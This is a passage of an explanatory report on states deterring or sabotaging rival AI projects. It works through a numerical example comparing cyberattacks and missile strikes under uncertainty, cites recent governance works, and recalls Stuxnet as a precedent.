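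Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or tampering with a model's training, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the threat alone could make states avoid provocative AI development, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable such an arrangement would be.

A weak signal can still threaten stability, because a state may have reason to attack even when the threat is probably not real. Suppose again that a rival's AI would do 100 units of harm to a state. A cyberattack would bring the state 10 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, and prevent 40% of the harm from the AI. A missile strike would bring it 50 units and prevent 90%. The cyberattack would be better than doing nothing if the state were more than 25% sure that the threat was real, and the missile strike if it were more than about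 56% sure. If the state were 43% sure, it would choose the cyberattack.

Better defences could make this more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In the example, a state that was 70% sure would prefer the cyberattack to the missile strike, because the expected net benefits are 18 and 13 respectively. If better security meant that the cyberattack would prevent only 10% of the harm, it would no longer be worthwhile, and the state would choose the missile strike.

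A demonstration that the developer meant as an advertisement could still provoke such an attack. The danger depends heavily on how much harm the state expects from retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and finds it hard to imagine one going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. If retaliation raised the cost of the missile strike above 90, the strike would not be worthwhile even for a state certain of the threat.

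Covert sabotage is easier to imagine because states have done it before. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.
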